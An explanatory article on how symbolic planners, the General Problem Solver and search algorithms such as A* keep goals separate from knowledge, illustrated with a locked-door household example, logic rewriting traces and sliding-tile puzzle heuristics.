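# Goals as interchangeable inputs in symbolic planners and belief–desire–intention agents

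## What it means for a goal to be a separate input

Symbolic artificial intelligence, which began in the 1950s and for some decades was most of what people meant by AI, uses programs that apply explicit rules to explicit statements, such as "the door is locked". Many of these programs were planners. A planner takes a goal and a description of the situation and the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Geffner and Bonet, in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, count the General Problem Solver of 1959 as the first planner. Belief–desire–intention agents, which date from the 1980s, store facts, goals and the plans under way separately. Programs of both kinds commonly kept the goal apart from the knowledge, so a user could enter a new goal without changing the knowledge.

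Later arguments about advanced AI assume that knowledge and goals can vary independently. The best known is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake and not as a step toward another), however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Planners look like a small working example of that independence, but people disagree about how much they support the thesis.

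### A person, some keys and a locked door

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives a very small example of a planning problem. A person is at home without the keys, and the door is locked. The goal is for the person to be outside with the keys.

A *state* is a description of how things stand, as far as the program represents them. Three yes-or-no facts matter in this house: whether the person is inside, whether the person has the keys, and whether the door is locked. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. An *operator* describes an action, giving the conditions under which someone can do it and the facts it changes. Suppose the keys hang on a hook indoors. Six operators then cover the house:

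| Operator | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Take keys | Inside, keys on the hook | The person has the keys |
| Hang up keys | Inside, has the keys | The keys are on the hook |
| Unlock | Has the keys, door locked | The door is unlocked |
| Lock | Has the keys, door unlocked | The door is locked |
| Leave | Inside, door unlocked | The person is outside |
| Enter | Outside, door unlocked | The person is inside |

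Anything an operator does not mention stays the same, so taking the keys leaves the door locked. artint.info's *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of an online textbook, calls this the STRIPS assumption, after an early planner. The textbook's example is an office robot that delivers coffee and mail, with five features that give it 64 states. Without the assumption, someone would have to write out what each action does in each state, and then redo all of it to add a battery level.

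Operators are easy to get wrong. Aiello and Georgievski's formal version of leaving requires only that the person be inside, so a planner using it could return a two-step plan in which the person picks up the keys and walks through the locked door.

The operators and the current state together make up the program's *world model*, which represents the current situation and how actions would change it. A *knowledge base* is a broader term for the stored facts and rules about a subject that a program reasons from. These can include rules that describe no action but help answer questions, such as the rule that anyone outside a locked door without keys is locked out.

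The *goal* describes the situation to bring about, which here is being outside with the keys. It does not specify whether the door is locked, so two of the eight states satisfy it. A planner can find one of them by brute force. In the starting state, the only usable operator is taking the keys, because unlocking needs the keys and leaving needs an unlocked door. The person can then hang the keys up again, which leads back to the start, or unlock the door. Leaving through the unlocked door produces a state that satisfies the goal. The *plan* is the sequence that worked: take keys, unlock, leave.

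The unlocked door is a *subgoal*, a goal the program adds as a step toward the one the user gave it. If the user had asked for the person to be outside with the keys and the door locked, the plan would have a fourth step, locking the door, which undoes the subgoal.

### Purpose in the instructions, purpose in a field

A programmer could get the person out of the house without any of this apparatus, by writing a three-line script: take the keys, unlock the door, walk out. No line of the script states the goal, which is only implicit in the choice and order of the instructions. The programmer, as Geffner and Bonet put it, solved the problem in his head and wrote down the solution.

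The script breaks if the keys are already in the person's pocket. A programmer could handle many such surprises by writing an instruction for each of the eight states, but the program would still have no separate field for the goal "outside, with the keys". To bring the person home again, the programmer would have to rewrite nearly all the instructions, whereas a user of the planner changes one line. Handling surprises and having a separate goal are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because planners tend to have both.

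A single run will not show whether a program is the careful script or the planner, because both would take the same three steps. Psychologists have the same problem with animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how they test for a goal by removing the value of a previously rewarding outcome, for instance by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops running to the old spot, they count that as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps running there, they call it a habit. Abel and Ho regard the ability of goals to combine with new knowledge about the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. A more direct check for a program is to change the goal and see how much else somebody has to change.

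That check can give a mixed result. Geffner and Bonet describe a program for the Blocks World, a standard toy problem about stacking blocks. It first moves every misplaced block to the table, working from the top down, and then builds the target towers from the bottom up. This works for any starting arrangement and any target, so the target is an input. But the program's knowledge of blocks is in its instructions, and it is useless for anything else. A planner takes in the operators as data too, so the same program can stack blocks or get someone out of a house.

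### Three claims

A person who says that a program's goal is independent of its knowledge may mean any of three things.

A goal can be a separate input in three senses. The weakest is *separate storage*, where the goal and the knowledge sit in different data structures. A stronger sense is *free substitution*, where a user can enter a new goal without editing the knowledge. The strongest is *equal competence*, where the program pursues the new goal as well as it pursued the old one. Each sense more or less requires the one before it, but none guarantees the next.

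Suppose the builder of the household planner considered only going out and wrote three operators: take keys, unlock and leave. The goal has its own field, so the planner satisfies separate storage. A user then enters the goal "outside, with the keys, door locked". The planner finds no plan because it has no operator for locking. The real door can be locked, but someone must add that operator to the planner's knowledge before it can reach the goal, so free substitution fails.

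An empty result does not always mean that the planner's knowledge is at fault. Even with all six operators, the planner finds no plan if the goal is for the person to be outside with the keys on the hook and the door locked, because locking the door requires the keys and the hook is indoors. That result is correct, and no accurate change to the knowledge would produce a plan.

Free substitution can also fail earlier, when the user tries to write the goal down. The program has no fact about lamps, so a user cannot give it the goal "the lamp is off". *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for a notation that lets different planners attempt the same problems, describes two separate definitions. The *domain* contains the "physics" of a subject, meaning its predicates (the kinds of fact it recognises) and its actions. The *problem* contains the starting state and the goal. In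 the manual's example, a briefcase travels between home and office, and one line of the problem states the goal that the dictionary and the briefcase be at the office and the paycheck at home. Aiello and Georgievski point out that one domain can serve many problems. But a goal may use only the predicates that the domain declares, so whoever writes the domain determines in advance which goals anybody can state.

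Some goals also fail to fit the goal field because they apply to more than the last state. "Never be outside without the keys" is a condition on the whole route, so a planner that tests only the last state cannot accept it as a goal. artint.info calls this a maintenance goal, as opposed to an achievement goal, which need hold only at the end. The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, where the programmer states the goal as a reward, a number attached to each experience. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 proof that some ways of sorting behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the most recent state. Goals are therefore interchangeable only within some range, which depends on the program.

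A planner can allow free substitution of goals and still lack equal competence across them. A program can try everything in a problem with eight states, but each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Thirty facts give just over a billion states, which a program could get through in under two minutes at ten million states a second, the speed Geffner and Bonet assume. A hundred facts would take it about 4 × 10^15 years. Planners therefore need *heuristics*, which are rules or estimates that guide the search toward a goal without guaranteeing the best route. Suppose the builder of a planner for a large house gives it the rule "first try whatever brings the person nearer the front door". The rule works well for going out. A user can still enter the goal "in bed upstairs, lights off" without changing the world model, but the program will spend its time exploring ways to reach the front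 door.

The PDDL manual has a less contrived case. Ghallab and colleagues keep their notation neutral between goals, but they say that most planners also need "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. They show what this advice could look like for the briefcase. Moving the briefcase brings its contents to one place and removes them from another, and the advice marks the arrival as the primary effect and the departure as a side effect. A planner that follows this advice may add a briefcase move to its plan to get the dictionary to the office, but not to get it out of the house, even though the same move would do both. Both goals are legal and the physics is the same for both, so the difference in how the planner treats them comes from the advice.

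Some goals are harder than others, so a longer plan for a new goal is not a sign of bias toward the old one. To judge whether a program handles the new goal as well as the old one, the fair comparison is probably with a program built for the new goal from the start. If that program would do much better with the same time and memory, the original program contains something specific to the old goal. A planner with no heuristics can also pass this test, because it favours no goal over another, but on a large problem it will do about equally badly on all of them. Geffner and Bonet say that generality makes planning computationally harder, and they describe the main challenge in planning as achieving both generality and scale.

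### When the goal goes in

All three claims also depend on when the goal changes. artint.info's *Designing Agents* distinguishes the computation a designer does in building an agent, the computation the agent does before it has to act, and the computation it does while acting. For goals, two categories are mostly enough. At *design time*, a builder chooses the goal and the program starts work with it in place. At *run time*, someone changes the goal of a program that is already working.

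A later chapter of the textbook, also titled *Designing Agents*, describes a delivery robot with goals of both sorts. Its builders could give it the standing goals of keeping the laboratory clean and not damaging itself, and people in the building could then give it deliveries as the day goes on. According to the chapter, tuning a model to particular goals makes the computation during action simpler and faster, but this is often impossible when the goals arrive only at run time. In terms of the three claims, free substitution at run time tends to reduce competence somewhat, at least compared with an agent whose builders knew the goal beforehand.

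A goal can instead be compiled into the program before it runs. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, thought classical planning unsuitable for producing actions in a changing world. In her formalism, Gapps, a programmer specifies what an agent should do by writing symbolic rules that reduce goals to simpler ones, and a compiler turns the rules into a fast parallel program. In the household example, the compiler would take the six operators and the goal "outside, with the keys" and produce a table with one action for each state. At design time, the builder can freely substitute another goal and rerun the compiler with the same operators, but the finished table has no goal field to change. The table is in effect the careful programmer's script, and someone who saw only the table might reasonably conclude that the goal and the knowledge had never been separate.

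Some arrangements fall in between. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues distinguish a goal's declarative aspect (a description of the state sought) from its procedural aspect (a set of plans for achieving it). They think agents need the description to reason about goals and the plans to act efficiently when the surroundings keep changing. An agent can accept a goal at run time and look up a procedure that somebody wrote for it earlier, so how new the goal can be depends on which procedures people have already written.

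Some current robotic systems can replace the whole goal at run time. *L3M+P* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot whose PDDL domain file somebody writes once. The robot stores facts about the house and the links between its objects in a knowledge graph, which it updates from its sensors and from what people tell it. When someone asks it to turn off the bathroom faucet, a large language model translates the request into a goal block, the graph supplies the starting state, and an ordinary symbolic planner works out that the robot must go to the bathroom and turn off the faucet. The next request gets a new goal block and the same domain file. People can word their requests in any way, but the goal the language model writes has to use the predicates in that file.

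## The General Problem Solver: one core program, several subjects

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon already had a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. In 1957 they began a successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), that was meant to work on other subjects too. Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, and Newell and Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), an early description of GPS, is dated 30 December, which probably explains why Geffner and Bonet date the program to 1959.

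Newell (1963) later gave a much more detailed account in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, which goes through one version routine by routine for readers who already knew its programming language. Newell says the project aimed to explore the general mechanisms of problem solving and to study how people solve problems. The second aim may explain the first. People do not seem to need a new mind for each puzzle, so a theory of how they solve puzzles ought to include a part that stays the same across puzzles.

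### Means–ends analysis

GPS works by *means–ends analysis*. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator that removes differences of that kind. If it cannot use the operator yet, whatever prevents it becomes the next difference to remove.

In the house with the locked door, the brute-force planner started from the actions available to the person, whereas means–ends analysis starts from the difference between the person's current location and the goal. Leaving would remove that difference, but the door must be unlocked first. Unlocking it requires the keys, which the person can already take. The resulting plan is the same (take keys, unlock, leave), but the program never tries hanging the keys up again, because that would not reduce any difference. STRIPS, the planner that gave the STRIPS assumption its name, later used the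 same method.

GPS organises this work with three types of goal, and each type has its own procedure:

- A *transform* goal is to turn one object into another. GPS compares the two. If they match, it has reached the goal. Otherwise it creates a reduce goal for the difference it found, and when that produces a new object, it creates another transform goal from there.
- A *reduce* goal is to remove a particular difference between two objects. GPS looks up an operator that bears on that kind of difference and creates an apply goal.
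- An *apply* goal is to use an operator on an object. If the object meets the operator's conditions, GPS produces the new object. If it does not, GPS creates a reduce goal for the mismatch.

Because these procedures call one another, a single transform goal from the user can grow into a large tree of subgoals.

GPS uses two hand-written lists to decide how to grow the tree. The *table of connections* lists the operators worth trying for each kind of difference, in the order to try them. The *ordering of differences* ranks the kinds of difference by difficulty or importance, and GPS attempts a subgoal if the new difference ranks as easier than one it was already working on.

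The differences are only symbols. A programmer wrote both the comparison routine, which outputs a difference when it detects some feature, and the table, which maps that difference to a list of operators. Newell remarks that the routine and the table each supply half of a difference's working definition.

### The core and the task environments

GPS-2-2 ran on a machine with about 32,000 words of fast memory, a word being one storage location. Newell gives a rough division:

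| Part | Words |
|---|---|
| Core | 4,700 |
| Logic | 2,100 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 900 |
| Input, output and monitoring | 1,100 |
| Programming language and additions to it | 7,200 |
| Working space | 16,000 |

Each goal took up 100 to 150 words of the working space. The first version of GPS soon outgrew its machine, which had 4,096 words of memory.

The core contains the procedures for the three types of goal. It refers only to abstract "objects" and "operators", not to the facts of any subject. Newell calls everything else that GPS needs for a class of problems a *task environment*. The logic environment includes the rules of logic, the routines that compare two expressions, the table of connections, the ordering of differences, and routines for reading and printing formulas. GPS works in one task environment at a time. To change subjects, a routine called Q79 blanks a fixed set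 of memory cells, so that nothing from the old subject stays in use, and then loads the new environment's list into them.

In the other environment, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. GPS receives the goal of having everyone on the far side. Keeping everyone from being eaten is a maintenance goal, which doesn't fit in that description, so the builders put it in the task environment as a test that GPS applies to the river banks. To make the missionaries expendable, a user would have to edit the task environment, although most people would say that only the goal had changed.

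The builders also had to write new code for this puzzle, not just data. They could express logic rules as patterns, such as "A or B" becoming "B or A", but boat trips do not fit that format easily, so they wrote a separate routine to carry them out. For some runs they replaced the top-level control routine, because they wanted to give the program a memory about as limited as people's. People who solved the puzzle with physical pieces knew the starting position, the current one and the one just before it, but often remembered no others. Newell describes the new control routine as reasonably general, but says nobody had tried it on any other task.

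### A sample run

The guide follows one logic problem from start to finish. The task is to turn the starting expression, R·(¬P ⊃ Q), into the target, (Q ∨ P)·R, with the permitted rewriting rules. The first reads "R, and if not P then Q", and the second reads "Q or P, and R". The two are logically equivalent.

Goal 1 is to transform the first expression into the second. The comparison routine first compares the expressions as wholes. Both have "and" as their main connective, and both contain P, Q and R once each. But R is on the left in one and on the right in the other, so the routine outputs the symbol for a difference in position. Goal 2 is to reduce that difference. The table of connections links it to a rule for exchanging the two sides of an expression, which has one form for "or" and another for "and". GPS rejects the "or" form because the main connective does not fit, and accepts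 the "and" form. Goal 3 is to apply the "and" form. GPS matches the expression against the pattern A·B, with A standing for R and B for the rest, and writes out B·A.

The program now has a new expression and compares it with the target. It repeats the cycle until no difference remains:

| Expression | Difference from the target | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| R·(¬P ⊃ Q) | R is on the wrong side | A·B becomes B·A |
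| (¬P ⊃ Q)·R | The left part has "if" where the target has "or" | A ⊃ B becomes ¬A ∨ B |
| (P ∨ Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A |
| (Q ∨ P)·R | None | |

The whole run takes ten goals. In the second row, GPS uses the ordering of differences for the first time, because it now has an earlier difference to compare with the new one. A wrong connective inside the left part counts as a smaller difference than a wrong position in the whole expression, so the program continues. The rule in that row produces "not not P, or Q", but a routine in the logic environment removes double negations before the program prints an expression.

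Newell points out that this run was easy because every rule worked at the first attempt and GPS rejected no goals. A longer trace that ends in the same expression, on the page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, includes a rejection. GPS considers a rule that does not fit the expression, but the mismatch it would have to remove is no easier than one it already has to remove, so it drops that subgoal and takes the rule for "if" instead.

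### Swapping the problem and swapping the subject

Each run of GPS begins with a sheet of specifications that names a task environment and a task. To give it another logic problem, a user writes another pair of expressions as the task. The operators, the comparison routines and the table stay the same. GPS therefore stores the task separately from these parts, and a user can freely replace one task with another within a subject.

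To change the goal, the user enters only its type and the objects involved, and GPS fills in the rest. Newell defines a goal as a description of the desired state together with the means of reaching it and the history of earlier attempts, so a goal in memory also lists the procedures that apply to it, the operators already tried and its place in the tree.

The range of goals is limited even within logic. A target must be an expression in the environment's notation. GPS also limits the complexity of the expressions it considers, so it cannot reach even a simple target if the route there passes through expressions that are too complex. The missionaries-and-cannibals environment contains only one problem, so it hardly tests whether a user can change the goal.

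Adding a new subject required much more work. Newell writes that it "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works", and gives the example of trigonometric identities, which the group had worked through by hand but had not yet run. The plan for trigonometry has eleven entries. Five are new, including the operators, the table of connections and the ordering of differences. Five come from logic, some only "to get started", and one is a general routine for checking whether two objects are identical.

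The pieces that must be added for trigonometry take some work. GPS does not recognise rules that run in both directions, so sin²x + cos²x = 1 has to be entered twice. Simplifying expressions (adding zero, multiplying by one, cancelling x/x) needs its own program, and the one the group wrote for the first version of GPS had about 200 instructions. Someone also has to decide how the program will do arithmetic, so that 4/2 becomes 2 while 3/2 stays as it is. Newell expected a few conceptual errors as well as ordinary bugs, even though trigonometry was chosen because it resembled logic. He thought chess would be much harder to fit to the program.

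Some of the difficulty came from the core. Its patterns have a fixed number of parts, so it can use the rule that A·(B + C) equals A·B + A·C, but it cannot represent the same rule for a sum of any length. Newell's plan avoids the problem by allowing only sums of fixed length. The core contains no facts about trigonometry, but the form of its patterns still limits which facts about trigonometry a user can give it.

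### How much the preparation did

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what GPS needs before it can start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, operators with their conditions, differences with tests to detect them, and a table connecting differences to operators. The planner in the house example needed only the first three items. The differences and the table are knowledge about which actions are useful for what, much like the "advice" in the PDDL manual.

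One could object that the person who prepares the problem does the real problem solving. Simon answers with an argument he had made earlier with Newell. If the objection were right, only the first of several tasks of the same kind would be a problem, since the preparation would already be done for the rest. That is a good answer for a second logic problem, since GPS still has to search for a solution. It helps little with a new subject, where somebody has to do the preparation again. Simon concedes that much of the effort of solving problems goes into structuring them, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

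The table of connections does help with new goals, because it lists operators by kind of difference and not by target. An unanticipated target still differs from the starting expression in position, connective or some other listed respect, so the table still supplies operators to try.

The house example shows that the ordering of differences is less neutral. Suppose a simplified GPS always works on the hardest remaining difference and rejects any subgoal that is not easier than the one above it. If location is ranked as the hardest difference, followed by the lock and then the keys, the program finds the usual plan for the goal "outside, with the keys". Leaving requires unlocking, which requires the keys, and each subgoal is easier than the one above it.

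If the goal is instead "outside, keys on the hook, door unlocked", a four-step plan exists: take the keys, unlock the door, hang the keys up, leave. The program again starts with location, so it takes the keys, unlocks the door and leaves, ending up outside with the keys in hand. Hanging them up requires being inside, but the program rejects the subgoal of changing location because location ranks above keys.

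Ranking the lock first, then the keys, then location fixes this, and the program finds the four-step plan. But this ranking fails on the original goal. The program takes the keys, tries to leave and finds the door locked, but does not address the lock because the lock ranks above location. None of the six possible rankings of the three differences works for both goals.

So a user can swap these two goals without changing the operators, but must also change the ranking to get a plan for each. In terms of the earlier distinctions, the program has free substitution but lacks equal competence. The real GPS-2-2 kept a list of untried subgoals that it could return to, so a bad ranking might have slowed it without stopping it.

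A good ranking of differences by difficulty can come close to solving a problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. If the person preparing the puzzle ranks a misplaced large disc as harder than a misplaced small one, means–ends analysis first tries to move the largest disc. The smaller discs block it, so the program next tries to move those to the spare peg, starting with the largest. This leads to the standard solution without a wrong move. If the ranking is reversed, the program begins by putting the smallest disc on the target peg, where it blocks all the others.

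Ernst, a student of Newell's, later proved a more general result of this kind. He gave sufficient conditions for GPS to succeed. Roughly, the differences must be ordered so that GPS can remove the easier ones without bringing back the harder ones. Whether a subject meets these conditions depends partly on how it is described.

### Ernst and Newell's test

GPS-2-2 had two complete task environments, a small sample for judging whether the program was general. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses the difficulty of finding one format broad enough to express many problems but specific enough for the program's methods to work on. Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, covers eleven kinds of task, including the river crossing, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, theorem proving, parsing sentences, measuring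 water with jugs, completing series of letters, and getting a monkey to some bananas. For each task, someone had to supply the objects, operators and differences in a form GPS could use.

The format mattered for goals as well as for knowledge. In the sample run, the user wrote out the target expression in full. Nobody can do that for an integral, because the target expression is what the solver has to find. The goal has to be a description that many expressions could satisfy, in this case an expression with no integral sign left in it. Extending GPS to integration therefore also meant changing what could count as a goal.

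One of the eleven tasks, the bridges of Königsberg puzzle, asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. GPS could not prove this, because a program that discards unpromising subgoals can run out of things to try without having shown that a problem is impossible.

The other tasks were mostly small puzzles and textbook exercises, and the test measured breadth. It is good evidence that one set of methods can work on many subjects after suitable preparation, but much weaker evidence of how well GPS would have done against programs written specifically for each subject, which is the comparison needed to judge equal competence.

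### The name

Complaints about the name began early. In 1961 Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of information science, attacked GPS in a book on what he called the myth of thinking machines. Garvey's *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist* (2021) revives this largely forgotten critique.

The better-known complaint came from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, whose 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" was a funny and rather harsh critique of his colleagues' habits, which he admitted to sharing. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that one of its targets is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer would like a piece of code to do rather than what it does. A programmer who calls a routine "understand" may start to believe that it understands. According to a passage quoted on C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*,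 McDermott thought the name GPS had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He proposed LFGNS instead, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The substitute name is a fair description of GPS. The local features are the differences, and the network consists of the states that the operators connect. The name also removes a confusion, because "general problem solver" suggests a program that could take any problem as it comes, whereas GPS needed a specialist to prepare each subject.

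But McDermott's name doesn't refer to logic or rivers either. A network searcher is still a general method, and the name doesn't affect the separation between core and subject. Newell's claims in the guide were also more modest than the title. He wrote that the program's name expressed an aspiration, and that the organisation of GPS was independent of the task "in many respects". By that standard the program did fairly well. The same 4,700 words of code could prove a theorem or solve a puzzle about getting six people across a river, and could find solutions that its programmers had not worked out beforehand. Newell later developed a general theory of agents that also separates knowledge from goals.

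## The goal test in search programs

GPS compares each new object with the goal and uses the difference to choose its next step. Many search programs instead generate states one after another and use the goal only to check each one.

### The parts of a search problem

A search problem has six parts:

- a set of *states*
- a *start state*
- the *actions* available in each state
- a *transition function*, which gives the state that results from taking an action in a state
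- a *goal test*, which takes a state and returns yes or no
- a *step cost* for each action, often simply 1

A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state that passes the goal test, and it is optimal if no other solution has a lower total cost. In the house with the locked door, the six operators supply the actions and the transition function, and the goal test is "outside, with the keys". Step costs fall between knowledge and goals. For example, a person who hates stairs could give them a high cost, which records a preference as if it were a fact about the house.

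In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1975) define a problem with only two parts, a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. In the six-part version, the generator consists of the start state, the actions and the transition function. They offer their definition as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something they don't know, or recognise it once they find it. A test for a solution can exist before anybody has a solution. For example, a chess player can easily check whether a position is checkmate, but no known procedure simply produces a winning strategy.

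### Blind search and the 8-puzzle

Breadth-first search puts the start state in a queue. It takes the first state from the queue and applies the goal test. If the state fails, the search tries every available action and adds any new resulting states to the end of the queue. It then repeats this with the next state. It tests states one action away before states two actions away, so if all actions count equally, the first solution it finds is a shortest one.

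This search is *blind*, because it does not use the goal to choose what to try next. The goal test can therefore be any program that reads a state and returns yes or no. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles and a blank sit on a 3×3 board, and a move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. A user could ask for the tiles in numerical order, or for a top row that adds up to 12, without changing the moves or the search. In GPS, by contrast, a goal had to fit the program's format for objects.

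A program may accept a goal that cannot be reached. The nine squares of the eight-puzzle allow 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but moves from any given start can reach only half of them, 181,440. This follows from counting the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one when the tiles are read row by row, skipping the blank. Sliding a tile sideways does not change the reading order. Sliding it up or down moves it past exactly two other tiles, which changes the count by two or leaves it the same. No move can therefore change whether the count is even or odd. If the tiles start in numerical order and the goal is the same arrangement with the 7 and 8 swapped, the count would have to go from zero to one, so there is no solution.

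Someone who picks a full target arrangement of the eight-puzzle at random thus has an even chance of picking an impossible one. The problem is worse for Rubik's Cube, whose states fall into twelve sets with no legal moves between them, as Korf (1997) notes in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*. Goals are still freely substitutable in these cases, as they are in the example of the keys on the hook behind the locked door. Given an impossible eight-puzzle target, breadth-first search goes through all 181,440 reachable arrangements, empties its queue and returns no solution. This proves that the target is impossible, which GPS could not do for the bridges of Königsberg. A looser target, such as one that specifies only that the top row should be 1, 2, 3, avoids the problem because some reachable arrangement always satisfies it.

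The time a blind search takes depends on how many states it examines. Newell and Simon note that if each state leads to B new ones, a search tree of depth D grows as B to the power D. In the 8-puzzle, an average shortest solution is roughly 22 moves long, and there are about 6.4 billion different sequences of that length when the blank starts in a corner. A program that remembers which states it has seen avoids nearly all of this work, because it never has to examine more than 181,440 arrangements. The 15-puzzle, on a 4×4 board, has about 10^13 reachable arrangements, which would take twelve days to examine at ten million a second. Rubik's Cube has 4.3 × 10^19, which would take about 137,000 years at the same rate.

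Blind search is this slow because a yes-or-no test provides so little information. It gives the same result for a state one move from the goal as for one thirty moves away. Newell and Simon remark that if solutions were scattered at random, no system could search more intelligently than any other. To do better, a program needs information about where the solutions are.

### An estimate that takes the target as an argument

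*A\* search* (pronounced "A star") gets that information from a heuristic. For each state n that it has reached but not yet explored, it calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting to n and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to go. It always explores the state with the lowest total next. If the estimate is never too high, it is called *admissible*, and A\* then finds an optimal solution. By the time the program selects a state that passes the goal test, every alternative has a total at least as high, and its true cost can't be lower than that total. If h is zero everywhere, nothing directs the search toward the goal and it is blind again.

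The usual estimate for sliding puzzles is the *Manhattan distance*. For each tile, count how many squares across and down it is from its place in the target, and add up the results. A move shifts one tile by one square, so the sum is never too high. Here it is for the arrangement 1 2 3 / 4 □ 6 / 7 5 8, with □ for the blank and slashes between rows:

| Target | Manhattan distance | Can moves reach it? |
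|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 / 4 5 6 / 7 8 □ | 2 | Yes, in 2 moves |
| □ 1 2 / 3 4 5 / 6 7 8 | 12 | Yes, in 12 moves or more |
| 1 2 3 / 8 □ 4 / 7 6 5 | 8 | No |

The same short routine produced all three numbers because the target is one of its inputs. In the last row, the true cost is infinite and the routine's estimate is 8, which is admissible but not very useful.

*Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations*, by Felner, Barer and colleagues, tested this approach with changing targets by searching for a shortest route between every pair of 250 randomly chosen reachable arrangements of the 8-puzzle, 31,125 searches in all. With Manhattan distance, the program generated about 3,000 states per search on average. A breadth-first search would have to go through about half of the 181,440 reachable arrangements to find a randomly chosen target. The program therefore kept a real advantage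 over blind search when the goal changed.

In a sliding-tile puzzle, the program can calculate Manhattan distance only if the goal specifies squares for the tiles. The goal "the top row adds up to 12" does not specify a square for any tile. The goal test can still check this goal, but the user must either invent a new estimate or go back to blind search.

### Knowledge about one target

Knowledge of a goal can also be built into the generator. In Newell and Simon's example, a program could solve the equation AX + B = CX + D by guessing numbers and substituting each into the equation. A better program makes only changes that preserve the equation's solutions and bring it closer to the form "X = some number", so it reaches the solution without a wrong step. Newell and Simon observe that the better generator already incorporates part of the test. If a user replaces the test with "the left side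 is larger than the right", the guessing program will probably find an answer soon, but the better program will still produce only the solution to the original equation, which fails the new test.

The strongest estimates for puzzles are computed from a particular target. Manhattan distance is often far too low, because tiles get in each other's way. Culberson and Schaeffer (1998), in *Pattern Databases*, replaced the calculation with a table. They kept only some of the tiles in the 15-puzzle's target arrangement, for example the seven along the right and bottom edges, together with the blank. A program then worked backwards from this partial target and recorded, for every placement of those pieces, the fewest moves needed to return them to their target positions. Solving the whole puzzle takes at least that many moves, so the estimate is admissible. Each table has 518,918,400 entries and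 took less than an hour to fill on a machine with 128 processors.

On a standard set of 100 starting positions, search with Manhattan distance generated 36.3 billion states. One table cut this by a factor of 346, another by 437, and a combination of half of each by 1,038, to 35 million. Running time fell less, by a factor of 6 to 12 depending on how many lookups the program made at each state, because Manhattan distance is so quick to compute.

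The table's entries are distances to one particular goal. If a user changes the goal test but not the table, the table still guides the search toward the old goal. The search may reach an arrangement that would pass the new test, but if that arrangement is forty moves from the old goal, its table entry may be forty, and the program may set it aside for a worse one. The only mistake needed for this to happen is forgetting that the table depends on the goal.

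Korf used the same technique to find the first shortest solutions to randomly scrambled Rubik's Cubes. Three tables, one for the eight corner pieces and two for six edge pieces each, occupied 82 megabytes and took about an hour to compute. Korf solved ten cubes, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18. A search to 18 moves took under four weeks with the tables, but would have taken over 250 years on the same workstation with an estimate of the Manhattan type. Korf also conjectured that the running time is roughly the number of states in the puzzle divided by the number of entries in the tables, so that doubling the memory halves the time. Grumser (2022), in a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, generated nearly a terabyte of tables and found that the relation still held. If so, a program can reach a target faster by storing more facts about that target.

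How much this matters depends on how often the goal changes. Korf says that the table must be computed once for each goal state. An hour of computation is short compared with a search of several weeks, but far too long for a driver who has just typed in a destination. Nobody has to write new knowledge for a new goal, because the program that built the first table can build another from the same moves. This is much better than GPS, which needed a person to order the differences by hand. Some later planners derive an estimate automatically for every problem they receive.

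### Using one table for many targets

For some puzzles, a program can reuse a table for a new target by renaming the pieces. The moves of the 8-puzzle do not depend on the tiles' numbers. If the blank is in the same square in both targets, the program can rename each tile after the one that occupies its goal square in the old target, and the old table then gives correct values. The blank cannot be renamed, because the moves depend on where it is. Allowing for rotations and reflections of the board, three tables (blank in a corner, at an edge, in the centre) would cover every target.

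In *Dual Lookups in Pattern Databases*, Felner, Zahavi and colleagues used renaming to read a single table in many ways for the same target. One of their puzzles has 17 tokens in a ring, and each move reverses four neighbouring tokens. Reading one table 34 ways instead of once cut the average search from 40 million states to 27,575. In *Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces*, Zahavi, Felner and colleagues set out when this kind of renaming is valid: every state is a rearrangement of the same pieces, moves refer to places and not to particular pieces, and every move can be undone at the same cost. Rubik's Cube meets these conditions, so Korf's tables could probably serve other target patterns too. The house does not meet them, because a door cannot be renamed as a set of keys.

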